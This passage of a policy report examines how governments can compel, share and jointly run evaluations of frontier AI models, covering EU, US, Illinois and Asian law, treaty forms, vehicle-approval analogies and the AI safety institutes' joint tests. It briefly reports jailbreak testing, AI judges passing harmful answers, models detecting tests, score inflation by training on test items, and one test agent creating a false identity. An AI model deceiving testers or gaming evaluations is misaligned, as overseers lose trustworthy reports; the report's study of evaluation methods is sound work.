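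Detailed rules on these evaluations entered into force on 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), the Commission can ask for access to a model's weights, its source code and the machines that host it. It can ask for every level of access the company gives its own employees, and more if the evaluation needs it. It can also make the company switch off logging so the company cannot watch the test. In urgent cases, it can keep a model off the market on first evidence of an infringement. A company that refuses access risks a fine of up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission has been able to impose these fines since 2 August.

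Federal AI testing in the United States is voluntary. Rozen (2026) reported in *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says* that the Trump administration finalised a set of voluntary cyber tests in August. The following month, six technology companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House. Sanger (2026) found in *Trump's AI safety pact revives Biden-era model* that the accord was similar to the pledges President Biden obtained in 2023, except that the companies also agreed to embed outside experts who can raise the alarm.

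Illinois became the third American state to regulate large AI developers, after California and New York, and the first to require a yearly independent audit, according to Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*. The auditor checks whether the developer has met the requirements of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which include publishing and following a safety framework, but does not have to test the model. Illinois can therefore penalise a company for breaking its own promises about testing, but the Act gives the state no power to run tests itself.

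The Asian laws differ from one another as much as the Western ones do. China's 2023 interim measures let regulators inspect AI services offered to the public and make companies explain their training data and algorithms. Japan's AI Promotion Act of 2025 requires companies to cooperate with government policy but has no penalties. South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the largest models to assess the models' risks themselves and report the results to the science ministry, which can investigate suspected breaches.

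| | Who can require an evaluation | Legal basis | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU | The Commission, which can test the model itself or appoint experts | AI Act, Articles 92 and 101 | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| US, federal | No agency has a general power | Voluntary agreements | None |
| US, Illinois | State law requires a yearly compliance audit from 2028 | Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for each later violation |
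| UK | Nobody; AISI tests by agreement | No statute | None |
| China | Regulators, for services offered to the public | Interim measures of 2023, Articles 17, 19 and 21 | Suspension of the service, and penalties under other laws |
| Japan | Nobody; the government can investigate harm and give advice | AI Promotion Act | None |
| South Korea | The law requires self-assessment, and the science ministry can investigate | AI Basic Act, Articles 32, 40 and 43 | Up to 30 million won (roughly $20,000) for defying a correction order, after a grace period of at least a year |

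These laws also cover different models. The EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, while Illinois and South Korea set the threshold at 10²⁶. A model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ operations would therefore face the strictest EU duties but fall outside the other two laws. A common text could avoid this disagreement by letting any member nominate a model for testing and leaving existing legal thresholds unchanged.

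### An institute that cannot compel access

When AISI lost access to new American models in September 2026, it had no legal remedy. A clause in an international agreement cannot give AISI a power that Parliament has withheld, but it could commit each government to use whatever legal powers it has to obtain a model for a joint evaluation. A government without such powers would ask the developer for the model and report a refusal to its partners within, say, ten days.

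A second promise is needed because the obstacle in September was reportedly a government's request, not a developer's reluctance. Governments could promise to give written notice, reasons and an end date whenever they ask a developer to withhold a model from a partner's institute. The US government could still have insisted on testing first, but the British government would have known how long the delay would last. American negotiators would probably demand an exception for national security, but the clause would still be worth having if the exception expired after a few weeks unless a minister renewed it.

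AISI could also test models under the EU's powers. The Commission can appoint outside experts to evaluate a model on its behalf, and AISI's staff are among the most experienced candidates. But the new regulation requires the Commission to consider any contract an expert has had with any AI provider during at least the previous twelve months. AISI gets access to models through agreements with the same companies whose models the Commission would want tested. Such agreements do not automatically disqualify an expert under the regulation, so the Commission could state in a memorandum that an unpaid testing agreement does not by itself compromise an expert's independence.

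### Trade secrets and freedom of information

A developer that gives an institute its weights, or a way around its safeguards, wants to be sure that nobody can obtain them with a public records request. Illinois has written this protection into its Act. The state's freedom-of-information law does not cover the unredacted audit reports, auditors' working papers or incident reports that officials hold. The Act also lets a developer confine auditors to its premises, forbid them to take notes, and redact trade secrets from the published report.

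The same Act shows how rules written for domestic use can obstruct foreign partners. Illinois officials may pass incident reports to the state legislature, the governor, the federal government and other state agencies. Foreign governments are not on the list, so a British or Japanese institute would have to get the report from the US federal government or the company. Article 78 of the EU AI Act creates a similar difficulty. It allows the Commission to exchange confidential information with foreign "regulatory authorities" under a confidentiality arrangement, but neither AISI nor its American counterpart is a regulator, so a cautious EU lawyer could conclude that neither qualifies.

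An agreement could address both problems by having each government name the bodies that may receive confidential material and confirm that its law allows it to send them the material. The recipient would treat the material as given in confidence, consult the sender before answering any request for it, and use every exemption its own law provides. The recipient could not promise absolute secrecy, since a court may order disclosure. AISI is part of a government department, so it is subject to Britain's Freedom of Information Act. The Act protects information received in confidence and information from other states, but the public interest can override some of that protection.

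Such a clause could also hide findings that are merely embarrassing. The drafters should therefore specify that it does not cover the fact that a test took place, which institute ran it, or what level of access the institute had and for how long.

### Classified findings

In 2024 the US National Nuclear Security Administration tested, in a top-secret environment, whether Anthropic's Claude could help someone build a nuclear weapon. An allied government would want to know the result before letting its own scientists use the model. But US law treats nuclear weapon design information as secret from the moment it exists, whoever produces it, and lets officials share it with other governments only under special agreements. Britain has had such an agreement since 1958, but most members of the Network have nothing comparable.

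Secrecy can extend to the tests themselves. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that the administration had not published the voluntary framework it finalised in August. The American institute, CAISI, has since become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). It has stopped publishing its research, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026). A partner that has seen neither the framework nor the result cannot tell whether an American test follows the common method.

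A workable clause would divide each sensitive report in two. An unclassified part would state the model's name, the kind of danger, the access the testers had, how confident they were and whether the result crossed an agreed threshold. The details would go into an annex, which governments would send only through their existing security agreements, since a new system for handling secrets would take years to negotiate. Recipients of only the unclassified part would still have to trust the tester, but they could act on a warning.

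### Voluntary results as evidence abroad

A company that voluntarily lets AISI test a model may later see the result used against it in a European case. For instance, AISI's public report in September on GPT-6 Astra described unauthorised attacks in simulations. Any Commission official could read it and ask OpenAI for more information. Nothing the two governments write could or should prevent this use of a public report.

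A confidential report is a harder case. Under the Commission's new regulation, anyone who voluntarily supplies a document for formal proceedings agrees that the accused company's outside lawyers and experts may get access to it. They must keep it confidential and use it only for those or related proceedings, and the Commission may refuse access in exceptional circumstances. AISI might accept this for its own findings, but it would be more reluctant if the document also described a method for drawing out weapons knowledge or contained something another developer had told AISI in confidence.

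Developers will share less if every voluntary test can become evidence. But a regulator that promised to ignore a dangerous result would be failing in its duty, and a memorandum could not release the Commission from EU law. A compromise clause would let the Commission treat a partner's confidential result as a reason to investigate, but require it to obtain the evidence for any fine through its own powers. This restriction would not apply if people were in immediate danger or if the developer had lied to the testers. The developer would face a fine only on evidence it could see and contest, but volunteering would still carry some risk that no drafting could remove.

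### States that legislate apart from Washington

An agreement signed in Washington would not determine what Illinois, California and New York require. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues that the three states have already created a national standard in practice, since frontier developers operate in all of them. Political support for the state laws looks solid, at least in Illinois. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* records votes of 52 to 5 in the state Senate and 110 to 0 in the House.

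The federal government has so far failed to override such laws. An executive order in December 2025 set up a Justice Department task force to challenge them in court, but Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) noted that none of the main attempts to override them has rested on a statute. The FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in July 2026, would have barred states from placing new duties on AI developers in three areas, including third-party audits. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reported that one of the bill's two sponsors, the Democrat Lori Trahan, had since outlined a version that would leave stricter state laws in place.

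Her party will control both chambers from January 2027. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cited a Politico report that she might proceed without her Republican co-sponsor. Some people who want federal action also want the states to keep regulating. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) quoted Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah, who objected to a three-year limit on state laws because "Three years is a lifetime in AI." Foreign negotiators therefore cannot know which American rules will apply in 2028, when Illinois's audits begin.

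Even a binding international commitment may not bind a federal country's constituent states under domestic law. In *Medellín v. Texas* (2008), the US Supreme Court held that Texas did not have to follow a ruling of the International Court of Justice, although the ruling bound the United States internationally and President George W. Bush had told state courts to comply. Congress had passed no law to put the commitment into effect. The Budapest Convention on Cybercrime addresses this problem with a clause that lets a federal country limit what it promises on behalf of its states. An AI agreement could copy the clause and add a duty to publish a list of the state laws that affect testing.

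Illinois also offers two ways to bring a common method into state law. First, its officials can accept compliance with a federal law, regulation or guidance document in place of the state Act, as long as the federal text is at least substantially equivalent and requires independent audits. Neither the current voluntary tests nor foreign rules would qualify. Second, each large developer has to publish how it incorporates "international standards" into its safety framework. If a company wrote the Network's guidance into that framework and then ignored it, Illinois could fine the company for breaking its own framework. This would give voluntary guidance some legal force without a new treaty.

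### Approving a treaty

Countries also differ in how they approve what their negotiators sign. An American treaty needs the support of two-thirds of the senators voting. Democrats will hold 56 of the 100 seats, so if every senator votes they would need at least 11 Republicans. The British government must lay a treaty before Parliament for 21 sitting days, during which the Commons can block it by passing a resolution. In the EU, the Council of member governments must approve an agreement, and in many cases the European Parliament must too.

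The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 shows the danger of tying an agreement to the slowest of these procedures. It cannot take effect until 44 named countries have all ratified it. The US Senate rejected it in 1999, and it has still not entered into force. An AI agreement on common methods could start once five governments had approved it, and others could apply it provisionally in the meantime, as far as their own law allowed. A limit on untested models would have to wait for both the United States and China, despite the delay, because neither would accept it before the other did.

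### Choosing a legal form

An agreement on evaluation can take any of four forms. A declaration states shared intentions and creates no legal duties. A memorandum of understanding between agencies usually creates none either, but it can set out practical work in detail, and an agency head or minister can sign it. An executive agreement binds the United States internationally without a two-thirds vote in the Senate, because the president relies on existing powers or on authority from Congress. A treaty in the American sense takes longer to approve, but it can support commitments that go beyond those powers.

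American law distinguishes executive agreements from treaties. In international law both are treaties, because the test is whether the governments meant to be bound. A binding text that the United States treats as an executive agreement would still go through British and European treaty procedures, so using that form would save time mainly on the American side.

The standard account of how governments weigh these choices is Kenneth Abbott and Duncan Snidal's *Hard and Soft Law in International Governance* (2000). It treats legal force as a matter of degree in three respects. Obligation is how far the text binds the parties, precision is how exactly it defines what they must do, and delegation is how far they let a court or another body interpret the text, settle disputes or add rules. Hard law is strong in all three, and soft law is weaker in at least one.

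Hard law makes a promise more credible, since a government that breaks it damages its reputation and may have to answer to its own courts. It can also reduce later bargaining, because the parties can appoint a body to fill gaps in the text when unforeseen disputes arise, instead of renegotiating it. But hard law takes longer to agree, because officials negotiate binding words more carefully and legislatures need time to approve them. Governments also give up some control over their own decisions, most of all when they delegate. If the facts change, a binding rule may commit them to something that no longer makes sense.

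Abbott and Snidal argued that soft law is often a better choice than a treaty when governments are uncertain about the problem, and that it helps states of unequal power reach a compromise. Governments can write precise rules that do not bind them, or accept a binding duty in general terms and work out the details as they learn. Test protocols suit the first approach, because a token limit chosen this year may be wrong next year. The promise not to withhold models suits the second, because its value lies in being credible during a dispute and hardly depends on the state of the technology.

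The US-UK memorandum of April 2024 was not legally binding, but it was fairly specific. The American commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, and the British technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, signed it five months after the Bletchley summit. It committed the two countries' AI safety institutes to develop a common approach to testing, explore staff exchanges and run at least one joint exercise on a publicly accessible model. By the end of the year the institutes had gone further, testing new models from Anthropic and OpenAI before release. They continued to cooperate after the US presidency changed in 2025. The memorandum was easy to agree and led to practical cooperation, but it gave Britain no legal claim when access stopped in September 2026.

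Making an agreement legally binding can weaken its content, as the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence shows. The organisation's 46 members negotiated it with the EU and eleven other countries, including the United States, Canada and Japan, and opened it for signature in September 2024. It obliges its parties to manage risks to human rights, democracy and the rule of law. It also obliges them to require testing before an AI system's first use, but only "where appropriate".

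Further compromises narrowed the convention. It applies fully to public authorities and to companies acting for them, but each party can choose its own measures for other private companies. A party need not apply it to activities that protect national security. The convention also exempts most research on systems that are not yet available for use, and much of the testing of frontier models happens at that stage. A conference of the parties follows up on the convention, but no court enforces it. The United States signed it under President Biden but is unlikely to join because President Trump has rejected global AI governance. The memorandum would have been more useful to a government that wanted access to unreleased models, but the convention gives legislatures and courts a lasting text to build on.

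### The vehicle agreement of 1958

Car makers and regulators have dealt for decades with a divide between legal systems that no treaty could remove. In much of Europe, the state must approve a type of vehicle or part before anyone may sell it. After the Second World War, each country ran its own approvals, so a headlamp maker had to submit the same lamp to one authority after another. In March 1958, several European governments signed an agreement in Geneva, under the UN's Economic Commission for Europe, to end these repeated approvals.

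The 1958 Agreement now has more than 160 separate technical regulations, and each country chooses which to apply. A headlamp manufacturer, for example, submits its product to the authority of any country that applies the headlamp regulation, and a laboratory tests a sample. If the sample passes, the authority grants an approval, and the manufacturer marks the product with a circled E and that country's number. Every other country that applies the regulation must accept the approval without repeating the test. The approving authority must also check that the factory keeps producing what the laboratory tested. A country that finds a faulty product can notify the authority that approved it and stop sales until the fault is corrected.

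The members have made the rules fairly easy to update. Since 2017, four-fifths of those voting have been able to adopt a new regulation, which takes effect unless more than a fifth of the members object within six months. Members that object are not bound by it. A revision in 1995 opened the agreement to countries outside Europe, and the EU, Japan, Australia and South Korea later joined.

The United States did not join. Under a 1966 law, American manufacturers certify for themselves that their vehicles meet federal safety standards. The federal road safety agency buys vehicles from dealers, tests them and can order a recall, but it does not approve models before sale. So the United States had no approvals to offer the members, and it would not accept a foreign authority's approval as proof that a car met American standards.

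### The vehicle agreement of 1998

The United States, Japan and the European Community negotiated a second agreement, under which members write "global technical regulations" together but do not have to recognise each other's approvals. Each member applies the regulations through its own system, so Europe can test for compliance before sale while American manufacturers certify their own products. The United States was the first to sign the agreement, in June 1998, and joined without a Senate vote.

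Countries can propose their existing national rules as candidates for a global one. A rule needs a third of the votes to join the list of candidates, and that third must include the EU, Japan or the United States. Adopting a global rule requires consensus, so any member can block it. A country that votes in favour promises to put the rule through its domestic procedure and report what happens, but not to adopt it.

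The 1998 Agreement brought the United States, China, India and Canada, none of which belongs to the 1958 Agreement, into the same technical work as Europe and Japan. One of its successes was a global regulation on electronic stability control, a system that brakes individual wheels to stop a skid. The regulation was adopted in 2008 and based on an American rule from 2007. The members of the 1958 Agreement then added the same requirements to their own rules. The American agency had tested and justified its draft before others had settled on theirs, which gave it the sort of influence that early drafters had over the Network's guidance.

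To draft rules together across different legal systems, members accepted only a weak duty to adopt them. They agreed on a global regulation for protecting pedestrians in 2008, but the American agency did not propose its own version until September 2024. In about a quarter of a century, members have produced only around two dozen global regulations. Manufacturers still test and certify many cars twice, and redesign parts where the rules differ.

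Governments could not simply declare the two systems equivalent either. In *Comparing Motor-Vehicle Crash Risk of EU and US Vehicles*, Carol Flannagan and colleagues (2015) used accident data to check whether cars built to the two sets of standards were equally safe. Cars built to European standards protected people better in front and side collisions, while those built to American standards did better in rollovers. Neither side could therefore accept the other's cars without giving up some protection.

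Diplomatic power did more to advance the recognition of foreign car standards in one summer than the technical forum had done in 27 years. During the tariff negotiations of 2025, Japan agreed to accept cars certified to American safety standards without further testing. The United States made no matching promise to accept cars approved in Japan. The EU and the United States declared that they intended to recognise each other's car standards. Japan's concession shows that a strong government can obtain recognition by linking it to trade, but it is not evidence that anyone had resolved the technical differences.

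### Which parts carry over to AI

The list of candidate tests would transfer most easily. Each institute could submit its own tests, with evidence that they work, and the Network could adopt some of them as common protocols. The duty to begin a domestic procedure and report on it would also transfer. CAISSI cannot make a developer use a protocol, but it could promise either to adopt it for its own tests within six months or to publish its reasons for not doing so. Faveri and colleagues use the term "regulatory interoperability" for deliberate overlap between rules, such as several countries writing the same standard into their own laws. The 1998 Agreement shows that governments can achieve some of this overlap even when their systems of enforcement are very different.

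The EU and American systems may not be as far apart in AI as they are in cars. In the EU, the developer of a frontier model evaluates it and the AI Office can check the work. This resembles the American system for cars, in which manufacturers certify their own vehicles, rather than type approval, in which a regulator must approve a type of vehicle before it is sold. China's assessments before a public launch come closer to type approval. The harder problem between the EU and the United States is that the United States has no federal standard for developers to certify against.

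Recognition modelled on the 1958 Agreement would need more adaptation. A headlamp's approval stays valid because the factory keeps making the same headlamp, but an AI developer may change a model's safeguards or tools within weeks of a test. A recognised result would therefore have to apply to one set of weights with stated safeguards and tools, and lapse when the developer changed any of them in a way that could affect the result. Vehicle regulations also set a pass mark, whereas most AI evaluations produce a score without any agreement on what score is too dangerous. Finally, a crash test is still meaningful if the manufacturer reads it in advance and builds a stronger car in response, but a developer that trains a model on the test questions may raise its score without improving the model in any other way.

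A six-month objection period would also be too slow. Governments could keep the main text short and put the protocols in annexes that take effect after, say, 30 days unless a fixed share of members objects. A member that objected would keep its own test and publish how the results differ.

These differences are a reason to start with common methods and leave a place in the text for recognising foreign test results. Governments could sign the part on methods now and list which foreign results they accept for each test, even if most lists were empty at first. The drafters should require each entry to be open to every institute that meets the same published conditions. Otherwise a government with enough leverage over trade could get its own results accepted and refuse everyone else's, as the United States did with Japan over cars.

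## Running joint tests

In a joint test, several institutes test the same models under a shared protocol. Institutes can get different scores from the same protocol, and they find out only when they run it. The Network has published three joint tests, all from its first year. Developers have since released far stronger models, so the old scores are useful mainly as a record of how the method worked.

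| | November 2024 | February 2025 | July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Led by | United States, Britain, Singapore | Singapore, Japan, Britain | Singapore, Britain |
| Models tested | Llama-3.1 405B | Mistral Large and Gemma 2 (27B) | Two for fraud and leaks, two for cyberattacks, all unnamed |
| Subject | School mathematics, reading comprehension, multilingual questions | Safeguards against five kinds of harm; cyberattacks | Fraud and data leaks by AI agents; cyberattacks |
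| Languages | 14, in one of the three tests | 10 for safeguards | 9 for fraud and leaks |
| Size | Three public benchmarks | Up to 699 prompts per language; 130,800 cyber attempts | 156 tasks per language; 119 cyber tasks, ten attempts each |

### Choosing the risk and the models

Members first have to decide which danger to test for, and each gains if the others' testers and translators work on a danger that worries it. The first joint exercise avoided this competition. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* describes this exercise, a trial run for the founding meeting in San Francisco. The three leads wanted to study their own procedures, so they used public benchmarks, at least two of which strong models had probably already mastered.

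The second exercise covered privacy, intellectual property, violent crime, non-violent crime and jailbreaks, which are attempts to bypass a model's safeguards. Notes by South Korea's institute, Korea AISI, list candidate topics for the third exercise, including multilingual and cultural questions, harmful content and bias, and cyberattacks. Members chose fraud, leaks of private information and cyberattacks. Kenya's institute then wrote ten new fraud tasks, on subjects such as phishing and impersonation, bringing its own concerns into a test with nine participating members.

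The choice of models determines which developers are examined. The first two exercises used only models with public weights, which let members without privileged access take part but did not examine companies that keep their strongest models closed. The third included one closed model, in the fraud and leaks tests. None of the three covered chemical or biological weapons, where members would find it hardest to publish a shared method.

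### Fixing prompts and settings

The testers then decide on the wording of the prompts, the token limit, the number of attempts, how their software picks out the model's answer, and the temperature, which controls how random the model's output is. In the first exercise, each institute made some of these choices itself, and they affected the results considerably.

All three leads tested Llama-3.1 on a set of school mathematics problems, giving it eight worked examples before each question. The American and Singaporean teams used the same eight. The Americans scored the model at 96.4 per cent, the British at 94.8 and the Singaporeans at 89.9. The teams then shared their code and output logs, and found that their software extracted answers differently and allowed the model different amounts of text for reasoning. After these differences were corrected, Singapore's figure rose to 96.2.

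A reading test produced a wider gap, which debugging could not fix because no one had made a mistake. The American team told the model to reason step by step, spent extra time refining the instructions, and got a score of 82.7. Singapore and Britain used basic instructions and got 77.5 and 73.3. The score depended on how hard the tester tried to get a good performance, so whoever writes the prompt partly controls how capable a model looks. A government arguing for stricter rules would benefit from a prompt that brings out a model's best work, while a plain one would help a developer hoping to avoid a finding of dangerous capability.

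For the cyber tests in the second exercise, members agreed on the prompts at the start and used one software framework, Inspect, which the British institute had written. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025) reports that this made the review faster. Using Inspect also benefited Britain, because other institutes learned to use its tool. Singapore benefited in the same way from its own testing platform, Moonshot, which it used to run the safeguard tests. The Network's 2026 guidance mentions Inspect and Moonshot as examples of suitable software.

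The cyber part of the third exercise made the settings themselves the subject. Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains*, report a baseline of ten attempts per task at up to 2.5 million tokens each. The testers then changed one setting at a time. Most changes made little difference. New instructions to the agent had no significant effect, nor did removing a single tool, and the choice of benchmark mattered far more than any setting. A higher temperature lowered the success rate of one model, which the report calls Model E, and left the other, Model F, largely unaffected. (The report's closing advice swaps the two names, apparently by mistake.)

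Doubling the token limit to 5 million produced almost no further successes. Model E used all its tokens on about 81 per cent of the tasks it failed in the harder benchmark, but mostly by repeating itself. If negotiators had relied on this result in 2025 to write a limit of 2.5 million tokens into an agreement, the limit would have been too low by April 2026, when AISI tested Claude Mythos Preview and performance was still improving near 100 million. Members would do better to agree on a method for setting the limit than on a fixed number. Seah and colleagues suggest first measuring how a comparable model's success changes with the token budget, then setting the limit past the point where more tokens stop helping.

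### Dividing languages and tasks

Members with little computing power can still contribute knowledge of a language and its culture that the leads lack. For the second exercise, members translated more than 6,000 prompts from English into nine languages, sometimes using machine translation for a first draft. Canada took Cantonese and Farsi, and Kenya took Kiswahili. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025) notes that Australia drew on researchers at Data61, part of its national science agency.

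Translators found problems that had gone unnoticed in the English tests. Even an accurate translation can test a model against the wrong country's law. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua et al., 2026) includes a Canadian account of a prompt about copying T.S. Eliot's poem *The Waste Land*, which was meant to elicit a copyright breach. But the poem's copyright in Canada expired on 1 January 2016, fifty years after the year Eliot died, so a model that helped would not have breached copyright there.

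Testing agents made translation harder. In the third exercise, the models had simulated tools, such as a program that sends money or reads a file, and members translated about 1,000 tools and 1,200 tasks. If a translator changed a person's name in the task but not in the tool, the tool could fail, and the agent might look safe because it had been unable to do harm.

### Running the tests

In the second exercise, Singapore ran the safeguard tests in all ten languages. Australia repeated them in Mandarin and Japan in Japanese, to check whether a different computing set-up changed the results. Britain ran the cyber tests, making 800 attempts at a public benchmark in English and Korean and 130,000 at one France had developed for internal use. In the third exercise, Singapore ran the tests on fraud and leaks, while Britain, Australia and the EU's AI Office ran those on cyberattacks. The European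 Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025) stresses that the office was one of only three members to run the cyberattack tests.

Besides gaining prestige, the institute that runs a test on its own machines sees the raw output first and can repeat a doubtful result or try a new idea right away. Other institutes also benefit when a second one runs the test. If Singapore alone had run the mathematics test in 2024, the members might have published the figure of 89.9 per cent without suspecting an error.

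Most of the safeguard results rest on one run per language. For the second exercise, Singapore did three trial runs in English and two in Japanese and judged them consistent enough. The third exercise's results on fraud and leaks also come from a single run for each model and language.

Some attempts failed because of faults in the test environment. The cyber testers found signs of such faults, such as a missing file or a timeout, in the transcripts of 40 per cent of Model F's failed attempts and 13 per cent of Model E's. In one case, the instructions called a file "encrypt.txt" when its name was "encrypt.py", which caused four of ten attempts to fail. A stronger model would probably have worked around these faults, but a regulator who read only the success rate could still have mistaken some broken tests for a weak model.

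### Scoring by people and by models

The institutes had thousands of answers to assess for safety, so they used another AI model as a judge and had people check its marks. In both exercises, Singapore wrote the guide for these human reviewers after discussion with the other members. Reviewers depended on the guide to decide, for example, whether a detailed factual account of a crime encourages the crime, or whether an agent may send a patient's data to a doctor without removing the patient's name. The government that drafts the guide answers these questions first, and the others have to persuade it to change any answer they disagree with.

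In the second exercise, human reviewers found 85.1 per cent of one model's answers acceptable on average across the languages, and 73.7 per cent of the other's. Results in most languages were slightly worse than in English. They were weakest on jailbreaks and strongest on intellectual property. In Kiswahili, the two models differed by as much as 31 percentage points in one category.

The AI judge disagreed with the human reviewers on more than 5 per cent of answers in six of the ten languages: Japanese (18.9 per cent), Telugu (15), Mandarin (10.6), Farsi (8.9), French (8.3) and Korean (6.7). Most often, the tested model had opened with a warning but then given harmful help, and the judge had accepted the warning as sufficient. One user asked about running a DNA test on a lock of a named man's hair. The model explained what the test required and advised consulting a lawyer. The judge passed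 the answer as factual and suitably cautious, but the human reviewer failed it for enabling the test.

Agents were harder to mark. The third exercise used two AI judges. One disagreed with the human reviewers on 15 to 36 per cent of tasks, depending on the language, and the other on 23 to 41 per cent. Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili had the highest disagreement rates in most categories. The judges were usually too lenient, though in Mandarin both were stricter than the human reviewers. In one task, an agent was asked to move money from stolen accounts, and the judges treated the request as harmless.

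The jump in disagreement rates from the second exercise to the third probably exaggerates how much harder it is to judge agents. The models and tasks also changed, and the organisers moved the judges' marks out of the reviewers' main worksheet after complaints that the marks might influence reviewers. If reviewers in the second exercise did lean towards the marks they saw, its disagreement rates are too low.

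Pass rates in the third exercise averaged about 46 per cent for the larger model and 23 per cent for the smaller. These rates reflect competence as well as safety, because an agent also failed if it refused a harmless task or could not use the tools. Incompetence can also make a model look safer. On leaks of private information, the Canadian team found that the smaller model did 8 percentage points better in Farsi than in English. After reading the transcripts, the team concluded that the model was worse at carrying out harmful instructions in Farsi. The team expects it to become less safe as its Farsi improves.

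### Comparing and publishing

With 156 tasks per language, a difference of 2 per cent is only about three tasks, so members could not responsibly rank languages by safety. Seah and colleagues found no consistent pattern across languages. English looked slightly safer overall, but only because of the larger model's results.

Members also had to decide how much to tell the public about individual models. The first report gave scores for a named model. Vij and colleagues named both models but didn't disclose which results belonged to which, and Seah and colleagues named none. Anonymity protects developers from embarrassment and probably helps governments take part without offending a company they depend on. But it makes the results less useful to a ministry that wants to know whether a system it has bought is safe in Hindi. The February 2025 summary also warned readers not to treat the results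 as evidence that any system was fit for release.

The work has had some influence on testing methods. In July 2026 the Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* cited the multilingual exercise as an example of testing safeguards across languages. The forum's members are frontier developers, so those best placed to fix the weakness at least know about the test.

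*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek et al., 2026) found no later exercise published by the Network as of October 2026. The British and American governments named the model in their test of Kimi K3 and published the results before the weights were released. This made the test far more useful to anyone with a decision to make, but only those two governments took part.

### What members have agreed since

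After the third exercise, the members turned from running tests together to writing down how to run them. The United States hosted their meeting in San Diego in December 2025, alongside a large machine-learning conference. AISI lists four points of agreement besides clear objectives, stated uncertainty, repeatable work and attention to languages. Evaluators should match their effort at drawing out a model's abilities to the purpose of the test, check the quality of their results (for instance by reading transcripts), describe each evaluation separately, and state the main findings in terms non-specialists can follow. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) called the consensus "preliminary".

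The July 2026 guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science turned some of this into instructions, several of which address problems from the joint tests. It distinguishes how a model produces its answers from how evaluators mark them. Marking should always be the same for every model. Prompts and settings may differ if the aim is to learn the most a model can do, because a prompt that suits one model may hide the abilities of another. This distinction applies to the 2024 reading test, where three institutes needed identical prompts to compare their own procedures, while an institute looking for the model's upper limit was right to refine them.

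A tester who keeps refining prompts on the same questions will eventually fit them to those questions, so the guidance divides a test into three separate sets. Evaluators explore on perhaps two to five items. They adjust prompts on a second set, typically 70 to 80 per cent of the total. They keep the remaining 20 to 30 per cent unseen until the final run and report only that result. The third exercise had 156 tasks, so this rule would leave between 31 and 47 for the reported score. Small joint tests would need more tasks before they could follow it.

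Under the guidance, evaluators should also start with small trial runs, keep complete logs, and report signs that a model has detected it is being tested. Testers in the third exercise had seen such signs. One agent created a false identity and used it to apply for a social security number, then cautioned that such "simulations" called for responsible use.

Two institutes could follow all this advice and still publish different scores. The document sets no minimum number of attempts and no limit on how much a judge may disagree with human reviewers. This looseness made the document easy to agree on, because no member had to abandon a method, and it suits large institutes that already have their own methods.

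Most of the questions that members left open in San Diego concern how far an evaluator's duties extend. They did not settle whether every test needs a theory of how the measured ability would lead to harm, how flexible a standard report should be, or how to test a whole product rather than just the model inside it. They also left open what evaluators should withhold and what they should prioritize when money is short. This last question matters most to the smaller institutes. It was still unresolved in the July guidance, which says members do not know whether a cheaper version of an evaluation counts as good practice.

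### Who controlled the shared method

Adan and colleagues used the published reports to record what each institute did in each of the three exercises. Ten members took part in each of the first two and nine in the third, which the United States did not join, giving 29 records. The researchers distinguished authority over design (deciding what to test and how to score it) from authority over infrastructure (controlling the computing power, data and access to models). The report on the first exercise names only its three leads and does not give the roles of the other seven institutes, so the table covers the remaining 22 records. In the table, "design" means contributing new tasks, tests or measures, and "support" means translation, marking or analysis.

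| Institute | November 2024 | February 2025 | July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | Led and ran models | Led and ran models | Led and ran models |
| Britain | Led and ran models | Led and ran models | Led and ran models |
| United States | Led and ran models | Support | Absent |
| Japan | Not recorded | Led and ran models | Support |
| Australia | Not recorded | Design, ran models | Design, ran models |
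| France | Not recorded | Design | Design, ran models |
| South Korea | Not recorded | Support | Design, ran models |
| EU AI Office | Not recorded | Support | Support, ran models |
| Kenya | Not recorded | Support | Design |
| Canada | Not recorded | Support | Support |

Every institute that led an exercise also ran models in it. Kenya and Canada have no documented runs. Kenya's role in the design grew from annotating answers in the second exercise to writing new tasks in the third, but Singapore ran those tasks and scored them under its own framework. Four institutes contributed substantially to the design of the third exercise without leading it, and Kenya is the only one of them with no documented runs.

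As with the Network's written guidance, governments gained control of the method mainly by doing the work early. Singapore and Britain had testing software and staff ready when the Network needed them, and the others fitted their work around what already existed. The United States also influenced the third exercise, although no Americans took part, because the testers used CAISI's version of one of the two cyber benchmarks. Neither national wealth nor control over the models can explain by itself which governments led. Canada is rich, but its record looks much like Kenya's. The United States has more control over the models than any other country and led once, while Singapore, which has no comparable hold over developers, led all three times.

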